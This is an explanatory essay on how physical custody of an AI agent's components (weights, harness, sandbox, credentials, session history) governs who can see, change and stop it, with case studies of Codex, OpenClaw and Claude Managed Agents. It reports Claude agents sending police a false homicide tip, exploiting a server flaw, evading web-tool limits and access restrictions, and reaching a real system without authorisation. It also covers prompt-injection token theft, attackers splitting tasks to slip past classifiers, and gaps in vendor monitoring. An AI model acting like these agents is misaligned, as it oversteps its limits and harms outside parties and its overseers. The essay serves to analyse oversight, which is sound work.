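# Physical custody of the machines that run AI agents as a means of governing them

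## The parts of an AI agent and who can hold them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can run code, send messages and use websites as well as answer questions. Some agents run entirely on the servers of the company that sells them. Others run on machines the user rents or on a computer in the user's home or office, and many are split across these places. Physical custody means possession of a machine that runs some part of an agent. Someone with custody can usually read the machine's disk, replace its software or unplug it, but how much control this gives them over the agent depends on which part of the agent the machine runs.

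### One request, followed through

OpenAI's Codex CLI is a coding agent that people install on their own computers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains step by step how it works. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The request goes first to the harness, the program that calls the model, passes on its tool requests and keeps the session's history. In Codex, the harness runs on the user's computer. It builds a long text, called the prompt, from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may read and write, the current folder and, last, the user's request. It then sends the prompt over the internet to OpenAI's servers.

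The server runs the trained model to produce output, which is called inference. It splits the prompt into tokens (short pieces of text, each with a number), and the model generates new tokens one after another. The output may be an answer for the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool. In this case, the model requests to run a command that prints the README.

The model cannot open the file because it only produces text, which has no effect until the harness acts on it. The harness runs the command in the sandbox, the isolated environment for the agent's commands, and collects its output. It then appends the request and the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model may respond with another tool request, this time to edit the file. According to Bolin, a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls before the model outputs a plain message telling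 the user that the diagram is in place.

Codex sends the conversation history with every request instead of relying on the server to remember earlier calls. One of Bolin's reasons for this is that some customers have asked OpenAI to retain none of their data. But over a long session, a vendor that retains nothing still receives the text of whatever the agent has read and the output of every command. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, but by then it has already sent the vendor the full text.

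The user and vendor also share control over the prompt. The user's side sets the instructions and the list of tools. OpenAI's server decides their order and adds the system message, which takes priority over everything else in the prompt. The vendor can therefore change how the agent behaves without touching the user's computer. However, the user can change a setting to make Codex send its prompts to any other server that accepts the same format.

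### The six parts

Six parts of an agent can sit in different places:

- Weights and inference. The model weights are the numbers that training produced, and whoever has a copy and enough hardware can run the model.
- The harness, which builds the prompts and carries out the tool requests.
- The sandbox, where commands run and files change.
- Credentials: the passwords, keys and access tokens that let the agent into an email account or a code repository.
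- Session history: the log of messages, tool requests and results, together with any notes the agent keeps from one session to the next.
- Outside services, meaning the websites, mail systems, chat platforms and databases on which the agent acts.

These parts can also share a machine. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first put the harness, sandbox and history in a single container, a sealed-off environment on a server. Code that the model wrote therefore ran in the same container as the access tokens. An attacker who planted instructions in something the model would read (prompt injection) only had to get the model to look at its own surroundings to steal the tokens, and could then use them to start new sessions. To prevent this, Anthropic kept the tokens where the sandbox could not reach them, for instance in a vault from which a separate program fetches them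 when a tool needs them.

The single container also made debugging hard for Anthropic's own staff. When a session froze, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container, which often held a customer's data as well. Anthropic operated the machine and could have looked inside, but it had reasons not to, and it concluded that it could not in practice debug that way.

After the redesign, the harness interacted with the sandbox only by sending a command and getting text back. The harness no longer depended on whose machine the sandbox was on, so a customer could hold one part while the vendor held the others.

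### What custody is supposed to give

Custody matters because it lets the holder see what the agent does, change it, and stop it. The holder can see the agent's prompts, the files it opens and the commands it runs. They can change its weights, instructions or tools, or tighten its permissions. Ways of stopping it range from switching off the machine to cancelling a single password.

Different people often hold these powers. A company that provides the agent's email account holds neither the model nor the harness. It sees only the mail that passes through its servers and cannot rewrite the agent's instructions, but it can lock the agent out by cancelling a token. A customer who holds only the sandbox can see all the commands run there and stop them, but cannot stop the agent itself, because its harness and model run elsewhere. In Anthropic's version of this arrangement, a new session waits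 in a queue until a customer machine is available.

The party that operates an agent may also be different from the one that has custody of the machine. A company that installs agent software in a rented cloud account operates the software, but the compute provider, which rents out the machine, has custody of the machine. The provider may be able to read the machine's memory unless the hardware encrypts it to keep the provider out (confidential computing). The industry calls it self-hosting whether the machine is in the customer's basement or in someone else's data centre. Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, reasonably complains that the term is meaningful only when one knows what is being hosted.

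### Five arrangements

Most agents fit one of five arrangements. The table shows who holds each part, and "user" includes a user who rents the machine.

| Part | Fully hosted | Own sandbox, hosted harness and model | Own harness, hosted model | Vendor's closed model in the customer's facility | Open weights on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and inference | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Customer has the machine, vendor owns the weights | User |
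| Harness | Vendor | Vendor | User | Customer | User |
| Sandbox | Vendor | User | User | Customer | User |
| Credentials | Vendor | Some with each | User | Customer | User |
| Session history | Vendor | Vendor | User, though prompts carry it to the vendor | Customer | User |
| Outside services | Third parties | Third parties | Third parties | Third parties, or none if air-gapped | Third parties, or none if air-gapped |

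The columns are a simplification. An agent can belong in two at once, for example when a customer keeps some old hosted tools beside a new private model. One vendor can also sell several of the arrangements. Anthropic's agent service, Claude Managed Agents, now comes in all three of the arrangements on the left, according to KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026).

Holding only the sandbox probably leaves the most room for misunderstanding. In a May 2026 announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic promised that sensitive files would stay within the customer's perimeter. The files do stay on the disk there, but according to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Self-hosted sandboxes*, tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic because the model needs the results to work out the next step. If the agent opens a contract and prints it, the text of the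 contract is sent to Anthropic. Anthropic also stores the agent's memory, and the sandbox holds a copy during the session.

A user who also runs the harness, as Codex users do, gains the log and the choice of model, but still sends every prompt to a vendor while the model is remote. Only the two arrangements on the right of the table run inference on the customer's premises. In one of them the model stays closed. Google offers its Gemini models this way, and Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes two versions. One is air-gapped, with no outside connection, and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The other runs on the customer's own hardware, stays connected, and has Google manage the software. The machine stands in the customer's building in both versions, but the terms are rather different. Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic have entered the same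 market, as Wheatley (2026) reported on 2 December in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*.

Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so the user needs no permission or server from a vendor. The machine's memory limits which models it can run. For a gaming-class graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). For cards with 12 to 16 gigabytes, it recommends models with 9 or 12 billion. For the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop computer for AI work, it recommends a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model compressed to roughly four bits per parameter, which makes the weights a little under 20 gigabytes. An individual can buy any of these machines, but the models that fit on them are small, so a user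 who insists on holding everything at home usually gives up some capability.

### OpenClaw

The best-known self-hosted agent of 2026 is OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer or rented server and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began it as a weekend project in November 2025. It went through several names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, and became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history, according to the code-sharing site's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. It had about 388,000 stars by 26 August 2026, but a star is a kind of bookmark, so this measures interest, not the number of running agents. OpenClaw supplies the harness, the memory and the connections to other services, but no model. According to its documentation, the owner can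 use a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another vendor, or run one locally. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and a non-profit foundation now looks after the project. OpenAI is one of several donors, and the foundation says that no donor has control.

A setting therefore decides which column of the table an OpenClaw agent belongs to. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, sessions, memory files and configuration stay on the machine that runs the harness, while prompts go to the model vendor if the model is remote. Messages go through the chat platform's servers in either case, so an owner who runs a local model and talks to it over WhatsApp keeps the prompts on their own machine but still sends the conversation through WhatsApp's servers. The same page states that the agent's working folder is not a hard barrier. Unless the owner turns sandboxing on, the agent can reach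 files elsewhere on the computer, even if the owner holds every part that matters.

### Owners and overseers

People who want custody of their agents mostly want independence from vendors. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Steinberger built OpenClaw to be "local-first", with an assistant's memories stored in plain text files on the owner's hardware and not in a corporate cloud. Businesses prefer to call this sovereignty. *The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026) describes companies that fear their staff will paste confidential proposals into public tools, and that dislike depending on outside suppliers. Andre Palaguine, who runs a firm that sells AI software for private premises, told Daftari that an organisation which controls and governs its AI in a secure environment can know that the AI belongs to it. Palaguine has a product to sell, but wanting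 that control is reasonable. A vendor can raise prices, retire a model or close an account, and a customer who holds none of the parts has little recourse. Paul Henninger of the consultancy KPMG does not see companies abandoning commercial vendors en masse, but he does see them taking more care over where they keep models and data.

Fazl Barez, who researches AI governance at Oxford, doubts that private hosting delivers as much as its sellers suggest. He told Daftari that a company can run a model entirely on its own servers and still have little idea how it works or what it might do. The objection applies mainly to the power to see. An owner with custody can read every command the agent ran and its entire log, and may still not know why the agent acted as it did. The objection also applies to the power to change, since an owner who can alter the weights needs to know which changes would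 help.

Overseers, including regulators, police and vendors' own misuse teams, fear losing the oversight that is possible when a hosted agent runs through a company. The company can read the traffic, refuse requests and suspend accounts, and courts and ministries know where to find it. Because it serves many customers, it may also notice patterns across accounts that would not be visible in any single one. Each part of the agent that moves onto the owner's machine reduces this oversight. Once the weights have moved too, the only outsiders left are the services on which the agent acts and the firms that supplied or rent out the hardware, and each sees at most a fragment of the agent's activity.

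Both concerns can be valid at once. A hospital hiding patient records from a vendor and a fraudster hiding a scam from the same vendor may use an identical set-up, and nothing in the table distinguishes them. The same organisation can also be both an owner and an overseer. A bank may want to keep its agents out of a vendor's sight and, also for confidentiality, to monitor closely the agents that its employees have installed on their laptops.

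## What the operator of a hosted agent can see and stop

Vendors of hosted agents use what they see across many accounts to enforce their terms of use. Most of what outsiders know about this enforcement comes from the vendors themselves.

### From sign-up to ban

Every request carries a login or an API key, which is a long password that a program uses to call the model. Either one identifies an account, which is linked to a payment card, an email address and the customer's network addresses. Anyone can fake these details, so vendors also look for accounts that behave alike. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on the previous eight months of cases, describes using such signals to trace groups of accounts to one organisation and ban them together. If an account seems to resell access, or to connect from a country Anthropic does not serve, the company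 can demand proof of identity and ban anyone who fails to provide it.

Vendors normally log the exchange and run classifiers on it, which are programs trained to recognise one kind of content or behaviour, such as an attempt to break into a network. Anthropic blocks a request when its classifiers make it confident enough that the request belongs to a prohibited campaign. A vendor that also runs the harness can step in later, after the model requests a command but before it runs. Anthropic has built such a classifier for its own test environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it looks for a model that is trying to escape the environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

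The model may also refuse a request because of its training. In one of the September cases, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic was using Claude, Anthropic's model, to produce propaganda for a radio station. The operator wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would go after them, and Claude refused. Because a refusal blocks one piece of output but leaves the account open, the operator was able to carry on, using anonymous sources instead.

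The operator of a server can also reroute a request to a different model, and the user may have no way to tell. A vendor could do this for safety, by sending risky questions to a model with tighter limits. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, of silently forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as coming from Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so it has an interest in the accusation, but anyone who controls the server could do what it describes.

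An account suspension takes effect at the agent's next call to the model, even if the harness and sandbox are on the customer's computer. If the vendor also runs the harness and sandbox, it can freeze the session and keep the files.

The vendor can also change the model or the server software for everyone at once. Attackers had been editing earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning, which they wanted as training material. With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from making such edits. Customers did not have to install anything, and attackers could not keep using the old server software.

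### The 2025 espionage campaign

In the best-known case, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign in mid-September 2025 by a group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to do most of the hacking.

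Anthropic could reconstruct the operation in some detail. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than a person could type. Far more data went into the model than text came out, so Anthropic concluded that Claude was sorting stolen information rather than explaining things to a human reader. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a member of the group spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic could also see that Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery.

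Anthropic did not catch the campaign at the start, though. The attackers posed as staff of legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and their framework broke the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. A classifier that judged one request at a time would have had little evidence of an attack. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The company does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long the group went unnoticed.

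The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so some probably kept working for days after it first detected the activity. It alerted the authorities and industry partners and warned affected organisations "as appropriate", without naming any of them. The public heard about it in November.

Anthropic did all this as the model's provider, since the attackers ran the surrounding framework themselves. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no vendor could have noticed the request rate or canceled the accounts.

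### What the 2026 cases add

The September 2026 report covers a much wider range of activity, from espionage and fraud to political propaganda. It suggests that a model vendor sometimes sees an operation before anyone else can. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites aimed at readers on six continents. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, but Anthropic connected them to a single account. They had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages by the time Anthropic removed the account. Most of the articles Anthropic identified had drawn little response.

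In other cases the ban came after the harm. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals whom Anthropic associates with the ShinyHunters extortion group copied over a terabyte of data from a technology company. Anthropic reports that some of the year's breaches took two to three hours. A team that needs days to map a campaign can prevent the next theft, but it is too slow to stop a breach that takes hours. Only automatic blocking would be fast enough, and it has to rely on requests that attackers deliberately make look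 ordinary.

Some offenders also recover quickly from bans. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba collected Claude's answers in bulk to train Alibaba's Qwen models, a practice called distillation. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. OpenAI and Google have also published warnings about distillation.

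Better safeguards on a model can do more than bans to prevent misuse of that model. Researchers at Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up. They moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Improved safeguards reach every user of a model, but the vendor usually sells other models, and users can also switch vendors. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic reports no misuse of Fable or its even more restricted Mythos models. The safeguards may be working, or the remaining misuse may be harder to recognise.

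### What the vendor does not see

A vendor's records can identify an attacker only if the account belongs to the attacker, which is not the case when an API key is stolen. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against political parties, media and think-tanks entirely on other people's keys. The hacktivist's software found keys that their owners had accidentally exposed, checked that they worked and rotated between them, so that the attacks blended into the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14 of them. The vendor has the full text of such an attack, but it is recorded under an innocent customer's name. Cancelling the key stops the thief but also interrupts the customer's own work until the customer replaces the key.

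Resellers cause similar trouble on a larger scale. A reseller buys access, often through false accounts, and passes on requests from its own customers. The vendor can read each request but cannot easily tell who wrote it or which requests came from the same person. The customers may not know which model receives their requests. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details.

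People can also divide their work between vendors. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to keep up conversations as thousands of invented people. They used other companies' models for images and quick replies, and hired real people for video calls. A vendor that handled only the images would have had little reason to suspect fraud. The 2025 spies similarly split an attack into innocent-looking tasks, but in the dating-app case no single company handled all the parts. Vendors can piece together some of such an operation by sharing what they find, as Anthropic did with the other AI companies in this case. Companies that only rent out machines may see little more than how heavily a customer uses the hardware.

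Some of the missing information has to come from outside the industry. Anthropic found the Central African propaganda operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence. Anthropic cannot see what happens to such an operation's content after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public research to learn whether anyone read it.

Under a zero-retention contract, the vendor agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and answers after it has responded. Its server still receives the text, so a classifier can examine a request and block it, but the vendor cannot review the conversation later. Without stored conversations, Anthropic would have had to rely on alerts, billing records and request counts in the ten-day investigation of 2025, and could hardly have established which organisations to warn. A contract can allow the vendor to keep traffic that a classifier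 flags, but the vendor would still have no record of whatever the classifier missed. A thief who steals a zero-retention customer's key presumably gets the same privacy.

Businesses have good reasons to want limits on how long a vendor keeps their data. A law firm, for example, cannot easily let a vendor keep its clients' documents for months in case one turns out to be evidence. But the less data a vendor keeps, the closer it comes to seeing only what an agent is doing now.

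### Private surveillance

Critics can object that this is surveillance by a private company. The vendor writes the rules, searches its customers' work for violations, decides who broke them and may pass the results to a government, all without a judge's approval. Banks also watch their customers for signs of crime, but regulators write the rules for that monitoring and check that banks follow them.

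The September report partly supports this objection. Anthropic identified two suspected hackers as undergraduates at a university in Hunan and knew that one of them was interviewing for a job at a security company. It also received text from people who had never signed up for Claude. An engineer who thought the requests were going to Moonshot's Kimi sent internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies, and Moonshot forwarded them to Anthropic. Another Chinese company, Xiaomi, replayed its users' conversations through Claude, along with the names and contact details of hundreds of people. Anthropic presents these cases as misconduct by the companies that forwarded the data, which seems fair. But the users had not agreed to let Anthropic read their work, and its investigators read at least some of it.

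The claims are also difficult for anyone else to check. One social media user overstated this after an Anthropic report that month, complaining that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" (The National, 2026). Anthropic publishes technical traces, such as the addresses of attackers' servers, which other security teams can compare with their own records, and Microsoft had separately reported the Russian group's method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi. However, the number of exchanges, the contents of prompts and much of the reasoning about who was responsible rest on logs that only Anthropic has, except for any that courts order it to hand over.

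Anthropic replies that it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services, and that publishing cases helps other developers and governments recognise similar misuse. It also points to operations that it stopped before they attracted an audience. These are reasonable arguments for monitoring, and a vendor that ignored evidence of a crime in its own logs would deserve criticism too. But it remains unsettled who should check whether the vendor bans the right people or reads more than it needs.

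AI companies get some outside review, but it mostly concerns their models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed parts of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), two weeks later, had better terms. Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive non-public data and could still make redactions, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. Neither review covered how Anthropic treats customers' accounts.

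### Being able to watch, and watching

A vendor is best placed to monitor an agent when the vendor is also the user. Yet Anthropic's monitoring record is patchy even in its own tests, where it runs the model, holds the logs, and has no customer's privacy to protect and no false identities to detect.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for sending tips to the police. Claude filled in the form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model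 Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, on a Wednesday in early October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable"; measured from the date of the tip, the delay was more than eleven weeks. The tip did no apparent damage, because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The website, an outside service, thus stopped the agent's action without knowing that an AI was involved, before the company that held every other part of the agent had noticed.

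Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several incidents, including the tip. In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on someone's server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

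A more serious case took longer to find. During a cybersecurity test in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents of this kind and found three, but the search missed a set of transcripts that included the January case. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, scanned them for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no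 others as serious.

The wider search is good evidence that a vendor can examine its records thoroughly when it decides to. But the January transcript had been on Anthropic's machines for about seven months, and it was found because an outside organisation was going to look. A vendor that keeps logs can discover a problem later, but it gets no warning from them unless it reads them.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has gaps in its monitoring. METR found several new vulnerabilities when it stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot exercise, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

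In its October report, Anthropic said it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It could do that with its own tests, but customers pay for agents that can use websites and send messages, so a vendor has to leave those agents connected and depend on the monitoring.

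## Running the agent yourself while the model stays with a vendor

People most often call an agent self-hosted when its owner runs the harness and the sandbox but calls a vendor's model over the internet. Codex works this way, and so does OpenClaw if its owner chooses a remote model. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for agents that work unattended for hours at a time, is a good case study because Anthropic handed its parts over to customers in stages during 2026.

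### From hosted to customer-run

When the service launched in April, Anthropic ran every part of it. In its launch announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, the company offered to handle sandboxing and authentication and to run the tools. A customer could interrupt an agent, send it new instructions or delete a session only through Anthropic's servers. Those servers also stored the conversation history, the state of the sandbox and the agent's output, according to the *Claude Managed Agents overview*.

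Customers could run the sandbox themselves from 19 May, according to ClaudeKit, a site that summarises Anthropic's releases. Anthropic kept the harness, the history and the model. The customer installs a small program called the worker, which checks a queue on Anthropic's servers and claims sessions from it. Each time the model requests a command, the worker runs it on the customer's machine and sends back the result. The worker needs only outbound connections, so the customer does not have to open the firewall to Anthropic. The same release previewed tunnels that let an agent use databases inside the customer's network, even if its sandbox is still at Anthropic.

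The commands still come from Anthropic's side, and the customer is responsible for limiting what they can do. Anthropic's *Security model* says that Anthropic does not inspect the software in the customer's sandbox and that the customer's firewall rules determine what the sandbox can reach. Anthropic also tells customers to keep their API key off the worker's machine, because the agent could read it there. If a customer rents the sandbox from a company such as Cloudflare or Modal, that company takes on part of the responsibility.

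On 12 November, Anthropic opened a private beta for selected customers in which the harness, the credentials and the session history also moved to the customer. According to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), the customer now runs a server program, its database and the workers. Only inference stays outside. The customer can send model requests directly to Anthropic, to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also sell access to Claude, or through its own gateway. Anthropic holds none of the credentials and, as KIberblick reports from the documentation, has no remote access to the server or its logs.

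The customer gains a complete record of every tool call and its result, which it can feed into its existing security monitoring. It also takes over work from Anthropic, such as installing updates and spotting unusual use. The server never deletes sessions for being old, so transcripts accumulate until someone deletes them. The agent's command line has all the permissions of the worker that runs it, and only the surrounding container or virtual machine confines it. A customer that serves several clients needs a separate installation for each.

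The customer can keep the credentials in its own vault. As in the hosted service, the sandbox cannot reach them. In *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, Pogorelec (2026) points out that Anthropic promises this only for certain kinds of tools and "supported API calls". An owner should check any other service before letting the agent use it.

### What still goes to the vendor

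According to the November announcement, agents run "inside your security perimeter", but every prompt, tool result and intermediate answer still goes to the company that runs the model. Vonk bases this point on Anthropic's documentation and has not run the beta.

Suppose an agent has to find out why a program fails its tests. The first prompt contains the instructions, the list of tools and the request, and is 5,000 tokens long. The agent then runs nine commands, and each result adds 2,000 tokens to the history. To keep the sums simple, the 2,000 tokens include the model's own short message asking for the command. The harness calls the model ten times, once at the start and once after each result, and every call carries the whole history so far. The first call is therefore 5,000 tokens long, the second 7,000, the third 9,000 and the tenth 23,000. Together they carry

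10 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) = 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000 tokens.

Only 5,000 + 9 × 2,000 = 23,000 of these tokens are distinct, and the tenth call contains all of them. On average, the harness sends each token about six times. The repetition affects the bill and the speed, but confidentiality depends on the 23,000 distinct tokens, because they are everything the agent has read.

An owner who controls the tools can reduce the 23,000 distinct tokens that the vendor receives. If each command returned a 200-token summary instead of its full output, the vendor would receive only 6,800. For example, an agent can count the failed payments in a million-row table on the customer's machine and pass on only the number. But the model often needs the details to work out the next step, and an agent that may run any command can print any file it can open. A list of permitted websites does not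 help, as Vonk notes, because it limits where the agent can connect and not what the model reads. Claude Code has a similar option for companies. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments*, the copy of the code repository stays on the customer's machines, but the session's content goes to Anthropic.

Calls to Anthropic's own API also carry three identifiers, one each for the session, the agent and its environment. They contain no names or content, although each encodes the time the customer's server created it. Anthropic can use them to work out which agent or session used the model, and no setting turns them off. They reveal little by themselves, but they would make it easier to piece together one agent's work from separate requests. By contrast, companies that use Anthropic's desktop app with another provider's servers can disable every connection to Anthropic.

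A customer of self-hosted Managed Agents can avoid the identifiers by buying Claude through another cloud company, which receives the prompts instead. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the technology Anthropic supplies to Amazon's and Google's clouds does not normally let it see what customers send to Claude there. The terms make an exception for certain models, and the same exception limits the protection a zero-retention contract gives.

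### Zero data retention

A zero-retention contract with Anthropic covers model calls from the November version, where the customer stores the transcripts, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. It does not cover the hosted service or the version with customer-run sandboxes, because in both Anthropic keeps each transcript until the customer deletes it. For a company that already has such a contract, this may be the best reason to run the harness itself.

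Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy, so it can have a record that a request looked suspicious without having the request itself.

The larger exception covers any model that Anthropic designates a Covered Model. For these models, the terms let Anthropic keep and review what customers send and receive, whatever it has promised about retention, even when customers go through another cloud company. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets the default minimum retention period at 30 days. Anthropic introduced this rule with Fable 5, citing misuse that included cases in which someone had stolen a business customer's credentials. Large customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic then let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until it could offer storage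 in cloud infrastructure they control.

The customers got what they wanted through commercial pressure. Keeping the harness and the database on their own premises gave them no say in how long Anthropic kept the prompts, and Anthropic can change its list of Covered Models again.

### When another model answers

When the November software uses Anthropic's own API, its default settings allow another Claude model, possibly a less capable one, to answer a request that a safety classifier declines. Anthropic chooses the substitute. The software does not announce the switch, but the owner can find it afterwards in the session's record. For some categories of request, Anthropic recommends no substitute, and the refusal stands.

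A vendor may switch an agent to another model because of text that no user wrote. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks on that model cover everything it reads, including files, search results and memory. An agent that opens a report on malware while fixing a server could therefore finish the job with a weaker model. Its owner might blame the poorer work on bad luck or a badly worded instruction.

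Because the owner runs the harness, they can turn off the substitution with a single setting. The agent then gets a visible refusal instead, but the owner has no setting that makes the original model answer.

### A reported duty to act within eight hours

On 13 November, the technology news site The New Stack reported that, under the new arrangement, customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. Owen (2026), in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, quotes the headline and notes that it leaves open what counts as a safety risk, whether acting means installing an update or shutting the agents down, and what happens to a customer who misses the deadline.

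Anthropic's public terms do not confirm the duty. The *Service Specific Terms* contained no such duty on 7 November, five days before the launch. On 5 December, the list of legal documents on Anthropic's website had no separate entry for self-hosted Managed Agents. Customers can join the beta only through an Anthropic account team, so the duty may well be in an agreement that only those customers receive. Under the public terms, Anthropic provides beta services "as-is" and limits its liability for them to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is less.

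If the report is right, the duty makes sense as a substitute for custody. Anthropic can repair a flaw in the hosted service, but it cannot reach a server in a customer's building, so it needs a promise from someone who can. Many businesses close for more than eight hours overnight, so the customer would need someone on call with the authority to stop the agents. If nobody responded, Anthropic could refuse the agent's model calls, though it would probably need help from Amazon, Google or Microsoft if the calls went through one of them.

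### Who can stop the agent

An owner who runs the harness can stop the agent by unplugging the machine. The next command never runs, and the vendor cannot restart anything. Unplugging the machine does not undo emails the agent has already sent, and a job it started on someone else's server may continue.

The vendor can stop the same agent remotely by refusing its calls, without knowing where the machine is. If it refused the fifth of the ten calls in the example, the agent would have run four commands and would not run the other five. However, the vendor cannot interrupt a command already running, delete the files the agent has collected or take back the passwords it holds. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, Anthropic's safeguards staff may also slow or limit an account when they suspect a violation.

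Vendors also use this power for reasons other than misuse. In early 2026, many OpenClaw owners ran their agents around the clock on Claude subscriptions, which cost a fixed monthly fee. *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, reports that Anthropic then changed a setting on its servers, and OpenClaw and several similar tools suddenly stopped working with those subscriptions, although nothing had changed on the owners' machines.

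Anthropic then changed its rules to match. From 18 February, its consumer terms barred people from using a subscription login in third-party agents, and it told them to switch to API keys, which are billed by use, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. On 4 April, Anthropic broadened the ban on third-party agents under subscriptions, citing the "outsized strain" on its infrastructure. By one estimate, more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations were running at the time. In June, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for agents, including third-party ones, but withdrew the plan about two hours later and promised to reconsider it.

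It is hard to blame a company for refusing to sell unlimited use at a fixed price, and owners who could afford an API key could continue. For those who couldn't, the effect was the same as a ban. The episode is also good evidence of how little warning a vendor needs to give, because the company blocked this use on its servers before it changed its terms.

Vendors also enforce regional bans by refusing calls. Anthropic requires customers to follow its policy on supported countries. A company in an unsupported country can own the harness, the sandbox, the credentials and the full session history and still have no lawful way to get the next answer from Claude. Enforcement is imperfect, and Moonshot, for example, forwarded requests to Claude, but Anthropic can end such access at any time.

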